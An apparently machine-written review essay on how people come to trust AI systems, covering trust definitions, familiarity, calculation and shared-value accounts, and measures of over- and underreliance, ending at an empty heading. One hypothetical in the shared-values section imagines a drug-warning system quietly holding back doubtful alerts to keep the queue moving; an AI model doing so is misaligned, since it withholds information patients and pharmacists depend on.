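# How people come to trust or distrust AI systems: familiarity, interest and shared norms

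## What trust in an AI system is, and three accounts of where it comes from

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the attitude that the system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This definition comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. Research on the subject predates present-day AI and grew out of studies of automation in factories, cockpits and ships, where too much trust and too little both did harm. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Researchers disagree about why people come to trust such systems. One account is that people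 grow familiar with the system, another is that they calculate that relying on it serves their interests, and a third is that they believe it follows values and norms they share.

Suppose an AI system warns a hospital pharmacist that the antibiotic a doctor has just ordered may interact dangerously with the patient's blood thinner. She cannot see how the system reached this conclusion. She can hold the prescription and ring the doctor, or dismiss the warning and dispense the drug. The patient may bleed if she dismisses a correct warning, but obeying a false one delays treatment of the infection.

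The system's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would warrant trust in it: how often its warnings are right, whether its drug data are current, and whether its makers built it to protect patients or to protect themselves from lawsuits. These qualities don't depend on what the pharmacist thinks. Her trust is an attitude based on her own estimate of them, which researchers call perceived trustworthiness. Reliance is acting on the system's warning, as she does when she holds back the prescription. She may do this without trusting the system, because hospital policy requires her to ring the doctor after every warning. Or she may dispense the drugs even though she trusts the system, because she remembers that this patient took the same two last winter without trouble.

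Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the psychological literature in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They stress that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it, because people infer a system's qualities from whatever cues reach them. One of their examples is interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a system reaches its output. Many designers expect it to raise trust, but the evidence is mixed.

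### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See arrange these pieces in a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Information and experience give a person beliefs, an attitude is an affective evaluation of those beliefs, the attitude contributes to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain. The pharmacist believes that most of the last dozen warnings were sound, feels fairly comfortable with the system, intends to act on this warning, and picks up the telephone. Her intention also depends on her workload, the effort of checking, the risk she sees and her confidence in her own knowledge of the two drugs. Even if her intention is firm, she may not have time to act on it. The chain is also a loop, because what she does affects what she sees next. A pharmacist who dismisses every warning unread learns little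 about whether the warnings are any good, so her low trust has little chance to rise.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, put trust one link later. They wrote about people in organisations, and for them trust is "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, and whether or not one can monitor or control the other. Three judgements about the other party feed this willingness:

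- Ability is skill within some particular domain. A colleague may deserve trust with a technical analysis and none with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the other party's wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A firm that pursued profit at all costs, with perfect consistency, would lack it in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle.

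A person's general propensity to trust also matters, especially before she has any information about the other party. She then compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation. If her trust is greater, she acts, which exposes her to risk in a way that willingness alone does not.

Research on trust in AI cites these two definitions most often, and Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, show how they fit together. People weigh their trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. In their example, a driver says that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, then stays on her usual road. This need not be a contradiction, because she may think well of the system but better of the road she knows. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that automation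 researchers probably took the word "attitude" from theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape use, whereas researchers who study trust between people usually speak of willingness. Lee and See define trust as an attitude for a practical reason. If "trust" meant the intention or the act, its effect would be hard to distinguish from the effects of workload or self-confidence, and the pharmacist's telephone call would count as trust even if she made it only because of hospital policy.

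People sometimes say they trust AI more, or less, than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, so far only a preprint, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. In an older study by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Lee and See, people said they preferred automated aids but then rejected them more often than they rejected human aids. Surveys of whether people trust AI and logs of how often they follow its advice therefore measure different things, and neither can substitute for the other.

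### Three origins of trust

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann is a natural starting point for the account from familiarity, though his own claim is more guarded. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, first published in 1988, Luhmann (2000) warns against confusing familiarity with trust. He argues that familiarity is unavoidable, while trust is a solution to specific problems of risk that people can reach only within a world they already find familiar. He also separates trust from confidence. People are confident when they don't consider the alternatives, as when they leave home every morning without a weapon, and they trust when they choose one course over others knowing that it may disappoint them and that they may regret the choice. A pharmacist who acts on warnings because everybody in the dispensary does so has confidence in Luhmann's sense, and she begins to trust when she notices that she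 could do otherwise.

Familiarity alone explains why the question of trust may never come up, but explaining trust takes a further step, from knowing a thing to expecting it to do what is needed. In 1986 Lynne Zucker, another sociologist, described one such step, a kind of trust that grows from a record of past exchanges. She distinguished it from trust based on a similar social background and trust based on formal institutions. On this account, acquaintance with an AI system, through its results or through general exposure, makes its behaviour predictable and so raises trust. Mayer and colleagues make a good case that predictability is not enough. The record must also be of something the person wants. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is entirely predictable, but his staff learn from this to keep bad news to themselves.

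The account based on calculation comes from economics and rational choice theory. According to Lee and See, the political theorist Russell Hardin treats trust as a judgement under uncertainty, in which a person uses what she knows of the other party's motives and interests to maximise gains and minimise losses. The economist Oliver Williamson held that trust in commercial life is one aspect of rational risk analysis, and he preferred to call it calculated risk and keep the word "trust" for close personal relations. Luhmann also separates trust from calculation. He writes that trust is possible only where the damage a person might suffer exceeds the advantage she seeks; otherwise she simply calculates and goes ahead. Mayer and colleagues add that if the other party's motives will lead it to do what one wants anyway, the two can cooperate without trust, because little vulnerability remains.

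Calculation therefore has formidable opponents as a definition of trust, but it remains a serious candidate for a mechanism that raises or lowers the attitude of trust. A pharmacist who knows that the vendor pays a penalty for every interaction the system misses has a reason to expect help from it, whether or not that expectation is called trust. Lee and See doubt the mechanism on psychological grounds. They think theories of this kind describe how much trust would be reasonable better than they describe how trust develops, since even expert decision makers seldom work through all the alternatives.

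The usual source for the third account is Sitkin and Roth's 1993 work on organisations. They distinguished reliability at a specific task from a more general congruence of values, which they defined as "the compatibility of an employee's beliefs and values with the organization's ..." (quoted by Mayer and colleagues). The two call for different remedies. Contracts, procedures and formal rules can support trust in an institution, but when someone has violated fundamental values, such measures do not restore trust and can damage it further. The pharmacist wants warnings that put the patient first. If she discovered that the system held back doubtful alerts to keep the queue moving, a stricter service contract would probably not restore her trust, even if every alert it did issue was correct. Applying the idea to AI stretches it, since Sitkin and Roth compared an employee's values with an organisation's,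 rather than a system's apparent priorities with its user's.

In a 1996 chapter on working relationships, Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker arranged similar kinds of trust in three stages. In the first, calculus-based trust, each party expects the other to keep its word because keeping it brings benefits and breaking it brings penalties. Many relationships never leave this stage. With repeated dealings, the parties may reach knowledge-based trust, in which each knows the other well enough to predict what it will do. A few relationships go on to identification-based trust, in which each party has taken on enough of the other's wants and values to act on its behalf.

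The kinds of trust in this account carry over to AI reasonably well, with knowledge-based trust corresponding to familiarity and identification-based trust to shared values, but the order in which they develop does not. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See discuss, operators read a description of what an automatic system was for and began with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen how it performed. Lee and See conclude that trust in automation develops according to the information available and follows no fixed series of stages. The pharmacist was introduced to her system through a training session and the hospital's endorsement, so she may well have had a view of its aims before she saw any of its warnings.

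The accounts disagree about what would change her mind. In each row of the table, one fact changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Familiarity predicts | Calculation predicts | Shared values predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees two hundred more warnings, nearly all sound | Trust rises | Trust rises as far as the odds now look better | Little change, unless the results reveal the system's priorities |
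| She learns that the vendor earns a fee when pharmacies switch to certain drugs | No change | Trust falls | Trust falls only if she reads the fee as a sign of what the system puts first |
| She learns that the designers ranked speed of dispensing above caution | No change | No change while she expects the same results | Trust falls |
| The possible harm is a fatal bleed instead of a rash | No change | She demands better odds | No change |

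High trust before she had seen any results or heard anything about the system would count against the familiarity account. The calculation account would be in doubt if she understood the news about the vendor's fee but trusted the system as much as before, or if she continued to distrust a system that she herself judged to be the better choice. The shared-values account would fail if she trusted an accurate system just as much after learning that its designers preferred speed to caution.

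In practice, much of the evidence for each account can also fit the others. A long run of good warnings makes a system familiar, improves the odds in a user's calculation of whether to rely on it, and may look like proof that its makers care about patients. An experiment that varies only the system's record can show that the record affects trust, but not why. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change what people know about a system's incentives or priorities while keeping its results the same.

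### What people learn about a system, and how they take it in

Lee and See instead distinguish three kinds of information that support trust. Performance is what a system does, such as how many of its warnings turned out to be right. Process is how it works, such as whether it checks the patient's dose and kidney function or only matches drug names. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended. Lee and See pair performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence, the three judgements described by Mayer and colleagues.

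People also use one kind of information to infer another. They take good results as a sign of a sound method, and a sound method as a sign of good intentions. They also use what they know of the designers' aims to guess at the method and the results. Trust suffers when these guesses conflict with each other or with what people observe. Trust based on only one kind of information also tends to be volatile, which would help explain why trust in automation sometimes survives a fault and sometimes collapses.

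Performance, process and purpose don't match the three accounts one to one. Familiarity is closest to performance, but long acquaintance can also teach a person how a system works, and general exposure may teach her only what it is for. Calculation uses performance to estimate the odds and purpose to judge the incentives. Shared values are classified inconsistently. Lee and See put value congruence under purpose, but Mayer and colleagues treat it as parallel to integrity, which Lee and See put under process. Purpose also combines the other party's motive to lie, which is a matter of incentives, with loyalty, which is not. If the pharmacist rates the system highly for purpose on a questionnaire, she may mean that its vendor has the right incentives or that it has the right priorities, and we can't tell which from her answer.

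Another distinction is how people process the information. In the analytic process, they use evidence to estimate how likely various outcomes are, and revise their estimates as they gain experience. This process includes both learning from a record and weighing the other party's interests, so evidence that people think analytically about a system supports both the familiarity and calculation accounts.

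The analogical process takes less mental effort. People judge a system by its category, such as approved medical software, or by reputation and rules. Lee and See cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues on alarms. False alarms make people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the effect. In the same way, a colleague's remark that the system is hardly ever wrong could lead the pharmacist to trust it without seeing its record. Trust based on a category can weaken when the category no longer applies. In a study by Malhotra and Murnighan, people who had dealt with each other under a binding contract lost much of their trust when the contract was removed.

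Lee and See give the leading role to the affective process, or feeling. They hold that trust is ultimately an affective response, and that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. Their main support comes from gambling experiments in which healthy players showed a bodily stress response, and began to avoid risky choices, before they could recognise those choices as risky. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such response and played much worse. These experiments provide evidence about decisions in general, and Lee and See infer that it extends from card games to automation. Even if they are right, this gives no special support to the account from shared values, because rude messages and repeated false alarms provoke strong feeling just as breaches of values do.

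### Whether a machine is something people can trust

Some philosophers object that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot genuinely trust it. Everett and colleagues explain the reasoning. Genuine trust needs a party that can have goodwill towards others or respond to commitments, and an AI system can do neither. They quote one critic as saying that "people trust people, not technology". On this view, the pharmacist relies on a program, and any trust she has is in the people who wrote, tested and bought it.

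Under the definition by Mayer and colleagues, the trusting person must perceive the other party as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they write, but does not trust the weather, because no identifiable other party is involved. This example seems to support the objectors, but the condition concerns perceived volition, so whether a machine meets it depends on how people see the machine.

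Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and the evidence suggests that they do. People apply social rules to computers and attribute personalities to them. In one preprint, participants found it sensible and natural to talk of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This is modest support, since people also say that they trust a ladder, but it does show that ordinary usage distinguishes AI from things we merely make predictions about.

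Experiments on older automation give a better idea of how far trust in machines resembles trust in people. In a 2000 study described by Lee and See, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was a human operator but was in fact the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when performance declined, but the decision to delegate depended on how participants thought others saw them only when they believed the operator was human. Their trust in the machine lacked the mutual regard that the philosophers have in mind.

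Lee and See answer the worry about goodwill differently. They grant that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions, so a user's beliefs about benevolence or shared values can be right or wrong. Pope's (2024) philosophy dissertation, *The Conditions of Trust*, goes further and denies that trust has one true form. It argues that all forms of trust dispose people to rely on others to achieve their goals, and that goodwill is one of the conditions that can produce this disposition. On this account, people can trust AI, and the pressing question is whether they ought to.

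That reply does not resolve a practical worry behind the objection. Everett and colleagues report the concern that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility from developers to their products. They cite a simulated drone strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system had assisted them. If the pharmacist follows a false warning and the patient is harmed, the system cannot be held accountable, even if it was natural for her to say that she trusted it.

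## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

A pharmacist using a warning system can err by following a false warning or by dismissing a true one. Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997. According to Lee and See, people misuse automation when they unintentionally violate the assumptions behind it and rely on it where they shouldn't. The pilots of one Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. People disuse automation when they reject something it can do, as the paper-mill operators did with their automatic controllers. Both terms treat reliance as all or nothing, which Lee and See admit is a simplification. For example, a pharmacist may ring the doctor about some warnings, look others up herself and skip the rest.

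### How well trust fits a system

Misuse and disuse depend partly on how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. If 80% of the warnings are right, the pharmacist overtrusts the system if she expects 95% and distrusts it if she expects 50%. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe calibration as the accuracy of a judgement of trust and note that other researchers use "warranted trust" and "appropriate trust" for a similar idea.

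Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the hospital tries three systems whose warnings are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the pharmacist thinks each is right about 80% of the time. Her trust is well calibrated for the second system, but its resolution is poor because it barely changes despite large differences in capability.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A pharmacist whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the system on drug interactions, where it is strong, but doubts it on children's doses, where it is weak. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, she becomes wary when a drug database update fails and relaxes once the data are current again. Without either, she trusts the system equally in every case.

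High trust is not a fault in itself. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

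### One hundred answers

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as behaviour in which a person follows the system's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Her rate of overreliance is the share of wrong answers she follows, and her rate of underreliance is the share of right answers she rejects.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A follows 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. User B follows 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones. User C follows 76 answers picked almost at random, of which 61 are right and 15 are wrong.

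| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 76 | 72 | 61 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 14 | 4 | 15 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 10% | 24% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 20% | 75% |
| Share of all advice followed | 90% | 76% | 76% |
| Final score | 79.6 | 81.6 | 64 |

The scores assume that a user who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one 60% of the time, and that a user who rejects a right answer always ends up with a wrong one. A gets 76 points from the right answers she follows and, on average, another 3.6 from the six wrong answers she rejects, for a total of 79.6. B gets 72 + 0.6 × 16 = 81.6. The system alone scores 80, so B improves on it, while A would have done slightly better by accepting every answer.

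B rejects twice as many right answers as A but still scores higher, because she also rejects ten more wrong ones. Compared with accepting everything, each wrong answer rejected gains 0.6 of a point and each right answer rejected loses a whole point. The result also depends on how good the user's own answers are. If B found the right answer only half the time when she rejected a wrong one, she would score 80, the same as if she had accepted everything. With yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, A would score 82 and B 88.

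The share of advice followed counts right and wrong answers together, so it can't be used to distinguish a user who spots errors from one who rejects answers at random. B and C both follow 76% of the advice, yet C scores 17.6 points less than B. A follows 90%, and so looks like the better user to anyone who wants people to use the system more. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), earlier research concentrated on maximising how much advice people followed.

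### Decisions that the advice could have changed

Rates of overreliance and underreliance can also be misleading, because a person who reached the right answer before seeing the system's may agree with it without relying on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only when the person and the system initially disagree.

The measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and they compare a person's judgement before and after the advice. In the notation that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, they are:

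Relative AI reliance: RAIR = ΣCAIR / ΣCA

Relative self-reliance: RSR = ΣCSR / ΣIA

CA marks cases where the person is wrong at first and the advice is right, and CAIR marks the ones where she ends with the right answer. IA marks cases where she is right at first and the advice is wrong, and CSR marks the ones where she still ends with the right answer. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

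B could have behaved in very different ways and still have an underreliance rate of 10%. These examples assume that she never abandons a right answer when the system agrees with it. If she was right on her own in 70 of the 80 cases where the system was right, its advice could help her only in the other ten. She took it in two of those, so her RAIR is 0.2. If she was right on her own in only 40 of the 80 cases, she took the advice in 32 of the other 40, and her RAIR is 0.8. RSR is calculated similarly. If she was right at first in ten of the cases where the system was wrong, and kept her answer in eight of them, her RSR is 0.8.

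*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out the eight possible combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision. Schemmer and colleagues' measures cover four of them.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Usual definition | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |
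| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | None |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None |

When the pharmacist and the system make the same mistake, the system's agreement may make her more confident in her answer, but neither RAIR nor RSR measures this effect.

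Researchers need both measures because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than explanations based on features alone. They also led to an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than no explanation. These ranges are too wide to show how large either effect is, but the directions suggest that examples made people more willing to accept both good and bad corrections.

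When most of the advice is right, people can raise their overall rate of appropriate reliance simply by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

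Researchers have not settled on one approach. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the usual definition and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The other two classed all eight outcomes as beneficial or detrimental, to capture how far the technology dominates its user. Overreliance can also be calculated in different ways. In the 100-case example, it is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user followed. In the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, it is the share of initial disagreements in which the user gave up a right answer. Readers therefore need to check the denominators before comparing overreliance rates from two studies.

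### What a mistake costs

User A scores lower than the system alone, so it seems that she should follow it more. But 14 of her 20.4 errors come from following wrong answers, so it also seems that she should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published experiments. In their view, the usual definition confuses two tasks: forming a correct idea of how often the system is right, and judging, case by case, whether it is more likely to be right than the user is.

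The usual definition also counts some reasonable decisions as mistakes. If a warning has a 99% chance of being right, the pharmacist should normally act on it, but if she does and it proves false, her decision is recorded as overreliance. Overreliance is also counted the same way whether her own judgement was almost as likely to be right as the system's or far more likely, although following the system is a much worse mistake in the second case.

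Guo and colleagues start from cases in which the person's own answer differs from the system's. The reliance level, γ, is the probability that she then goes with the system:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

To find the appropriate level, they imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. Her reliance level is the appropriate one. A real person overrelies if her γ is higher and underrelies if it is lower. Four average payoffs then show what her mistakes cost:

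- R₀ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the system or always following the person's own answers.
- R is what the rational decision-maker earns.
- Rₘ is the most that the rational decision-maker could earn if she had to follow the system exactly as often as the real person does.
- P is what the real person earns (the paper writes it as B).

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − P) / (R − R₀)

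Reliance loss is the drop in decision performance from following the system too often or too seldom, while discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and a system disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right each time, and each right decision earns a point. The system is right in 90% of the 60 routine cases but only 25% of the 40 unusual ones. Always following the system earns 64 points and never following it earns 36, so R₀ is 64. The rational decision-maker follows the system in the routine cases and the person in the unusual ones. She earns 54 + 30 = 84 points, and the appropriate reliance level is 60%.

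The real person follows the system in 70 cases, 50 of them routine and 20 unusual, and earns 66 points. If the rational decision-maker also had to follow it 70 times, she would choose all the routine cases and ten unusual ones, and earn 79. Reliance loss is therefore (84 − 79) / 20 = 0.25, and discrimination loss is (79 − 66) / 20 = 0.65. This person mainly needs help recognising unusual cases, because a warning to trust the system less would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

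Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. They followed it more often than the rational decision-maker would have, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. The reanalysis found that following the system too often reduced participants' performance very little, much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

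The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding what its designers were looking for. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI system was so much better at this that even the rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' answers.

The third reanalysis is of a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the system's, while others saw the system's from the start. Deciding first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. RAIR, RSR and γ all depend on knowing what a person would have decided unaided, but asking for that decision may change the reliance that researchers want to measure. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked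 participants for a first decision.

Guo and colleagues' measure assumes that people choose between two answers, so it does not cover a doctor who settles on a dose halfway between her own estimate and the system's. In their main results, R is an upper bound, calculated as though the data already contained the truth about each case. This can exaggerate how well people could have told cases apart, though they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

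### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

People's reports of their own trust or reliance predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance followed the AI system's advice more often, with a correlation of .425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Reported reliance correlated more weakly with use of the system's explanations (.26), and people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

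A questionnaire usually measures one overall impression, but behaviour consists of many decisions about particular answers, and trust is only one influence on each. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

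Even if questionnaires predicted behaviour perfectly, they would not show whether the behaviour was appropriate. User A might well say that the system is right 80% of the time, and her trust would then be perfectly calibrated on average. She would still follow 14 of the 20 wrong answers, because she can know the average without knowing which answers are wrong. She also can't report these mistakes on a questionnaire, since she would presumably have rejected the answers if she had recognised them as wrong.

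*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) reports a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea. Respondents were asked whether their trust matched the performance of an AI system they had used, and whether they could judge when to trust it. Those who trusted the system more reported better calibration (a standardised coefficient of 0.631), and those who reported better calibration also reported relying on the system more (0.600). This pattern would appear whether respondents were well-calibrated users of good systems or overconfident users of bad ones. Rehman acknowledges that the study did not measure how well the systems performed, so perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration.

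Self-reports are more informative when researchers can check them against a fact. *Knowing About Knowing* measures miscalibration as the difference between the number of tasks participants think they got right and the number they actually got right. Researchers could also ask participants how many tasks they think the AI system got right, which would test their calibration about the system but not their ability to identify its errors.

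### Decisions without a known right answer

All these measures of appropriate reliance require someone to know which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that in many real decisions nobody knows this. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. On the usual definition this is appropriate reliance, because the tool was right and the hiker followed it. Benk and Sokol doubt that this classification shows much about whether the hiker decided well.

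They argue that calibration requires a known right answer. Anyone with a map can check which path is shorter, but nobody can say in advance which one will not lead to an injury. The pharmacist has a similar problem even afterwards, because if she holds back the prescription and the doctor changes it, nobody learns whether this patient would have bled on the original one.

Calibration also presupposes stable goals. An AI system may change what its user believes or wants, which would also change the standard for judging its advice. Finally, calibration presupposes a fixed decision frame, in which the options, possible consequences and objectives are settled. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced walker, but a choice between left and right leaves out these options.

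Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list all the relevant states and consequences, even if they don't yet know the probabilities, whereas in a large world they can't complete the list. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility theory to large worlds. Benk and Sokol say that Guo and colleagues' framework works only in small worlds, since it assumes known payoffs and a best possible choice. They want researchers to also study how people decide whether to delegate a choice at all, and how people work out their goals and options in the first place.

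Hullman, Kale and Hartline reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 paper. Hullman and Hartline also worked on Guo and colleagues' framework. According to Benk and Sokol, the paper shows that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often leave the decision problem underspecified. The three researchers argue that studies without a utility-based framework cannot support rigorous claims about what people should have done, and that readers should treat such studies as mainly descriptive.

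A good argument for this demand is that experimenters can't identify mistakes unless the problem is well specified. Guo and colleagues say such a problem contains the possible states of the world, the process that generates them, the available actions, the information people receive, and a rule for scoring their choices. Suppose an experimenter asks volunteers to play the pharmacist but doesn't say how bad a needless call is compared with a missed bleed. One volunteer rings the doctor after every warning. The experimenter can report that the volunteer followed every false warning but can't call this a mistake, because ringing every time is the best policy if a missed bleed is bad enough.

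Hullman and colleagues hold that nobody can call a choice wrong without a standard, and they want experimenters to either supply one or only describe what people choose. Benk and Sokol agree that this judgment requires a standard, but reply that supplying one often replaces the real decision with an easier one.

The hiker example does not decisively refute Hullman and colleagues. If safety mattered more than distance, the scoring rule should have included it, and including it would have exposed the problem. In Lee and See's terms, the hiker's trust lacked functional specificity, because the tool was accurate about distance but the hiker relied on it for safety. Changing goals are harder to deal with. If a person wants something different after consulting an AI system, the experimenter must decide whether to score her choice by her earlier or later goals, and decision theory alone does not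 settle which.

The objection is strongest for advice from generative AI, meaning systems that write text or produce images on request. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed the existing measures mainly for tasks where a user accepts or rejects an answer that is known to be right or wrong, and that much generative output can't be judged this way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and object only to its use as a general-purpose standard. A hospital can test its warning system on past cases with known outcomes, so overreliance keeps its ordinary meaning there. An experimenter who studies advice on whether to leave a job can measure how far the advice moved people, but may be unable to tell whether it moved them too far.

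## Familiarity with a system's record: how trust rises and falls with performance

A pharmacist who works with a warning system for a year sees thousands of its results. If familiarity explains her trust, that trust develops from this record in a repeating cycle. When she finds out whether a warning was sound, she judges what this reveals about the system and trusts it more or less. Her trust then affects what she sees next, because she acts on more warnings and checks fewer of them when it rises, and returns to her own reference books when it falls.

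Lee and See point out that people can watch a system without relying on it if it only supplies information. A pharmacist who doubts a warning about two drugs can look them up and discover that the system was right. This is harder with a system that carries out actions, because an operator who takes over a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would have run it. Small differences in trust can then grow. One operator trusts the controller slightly more than her colleague does, so she switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more. Her colleague stays with manual control and never sees the evidence that might change his mind.

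### Faults in a simulated juice plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published the experiment that later models of this cycle start from. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, and after each trial they rated their trust from 1 to 10, as Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues recount in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023). Two things influenced the ratings: how efficiently the plant turned input into output, and whether a fault had occurred. Earlier trials mattered as well as the latest one, so Lee and Moray described trust with a time-series equation:

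T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's performance, and F records whether there was a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The three φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random noise.

If φ₁ is 0.7 and a fault immediately lowers trust by two points, the loss shrinks to 1.4 points after the next trial, about 1 point after the second, and about a third of a point after the fifth. This assumes that nothing else goes wrong and leaves aside the carry-over from the fault itself (φ₃).

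Lee and See describe trust as having inertia. After a temporary failure, trust falls and then recovers, though not instantly. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand it and learn to work around it. Lee and Moray also found that trust did not recover fully when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could not easily see the improvement.

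Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, then predicted when people would use the plant's three automatic controllers. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. That is a close fit for human behaviour, although trust accounts for only part of it. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation for trust adds past trust, performance and faults together without a stated reason. Applying the equation outside the juice plant also requires new definitions of performance and faults.

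In their 1992 conference paper *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray report that operators took over by hand when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances hampered manual control, very few switched to the automatic controllers, and the rest carried on by hand even when this led to catastrophic failure. If people simply followed the better record, they should have switched to automatic control as readily as to manual control. Confidence in their own skill may have held them back.

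### What counts as a bad result

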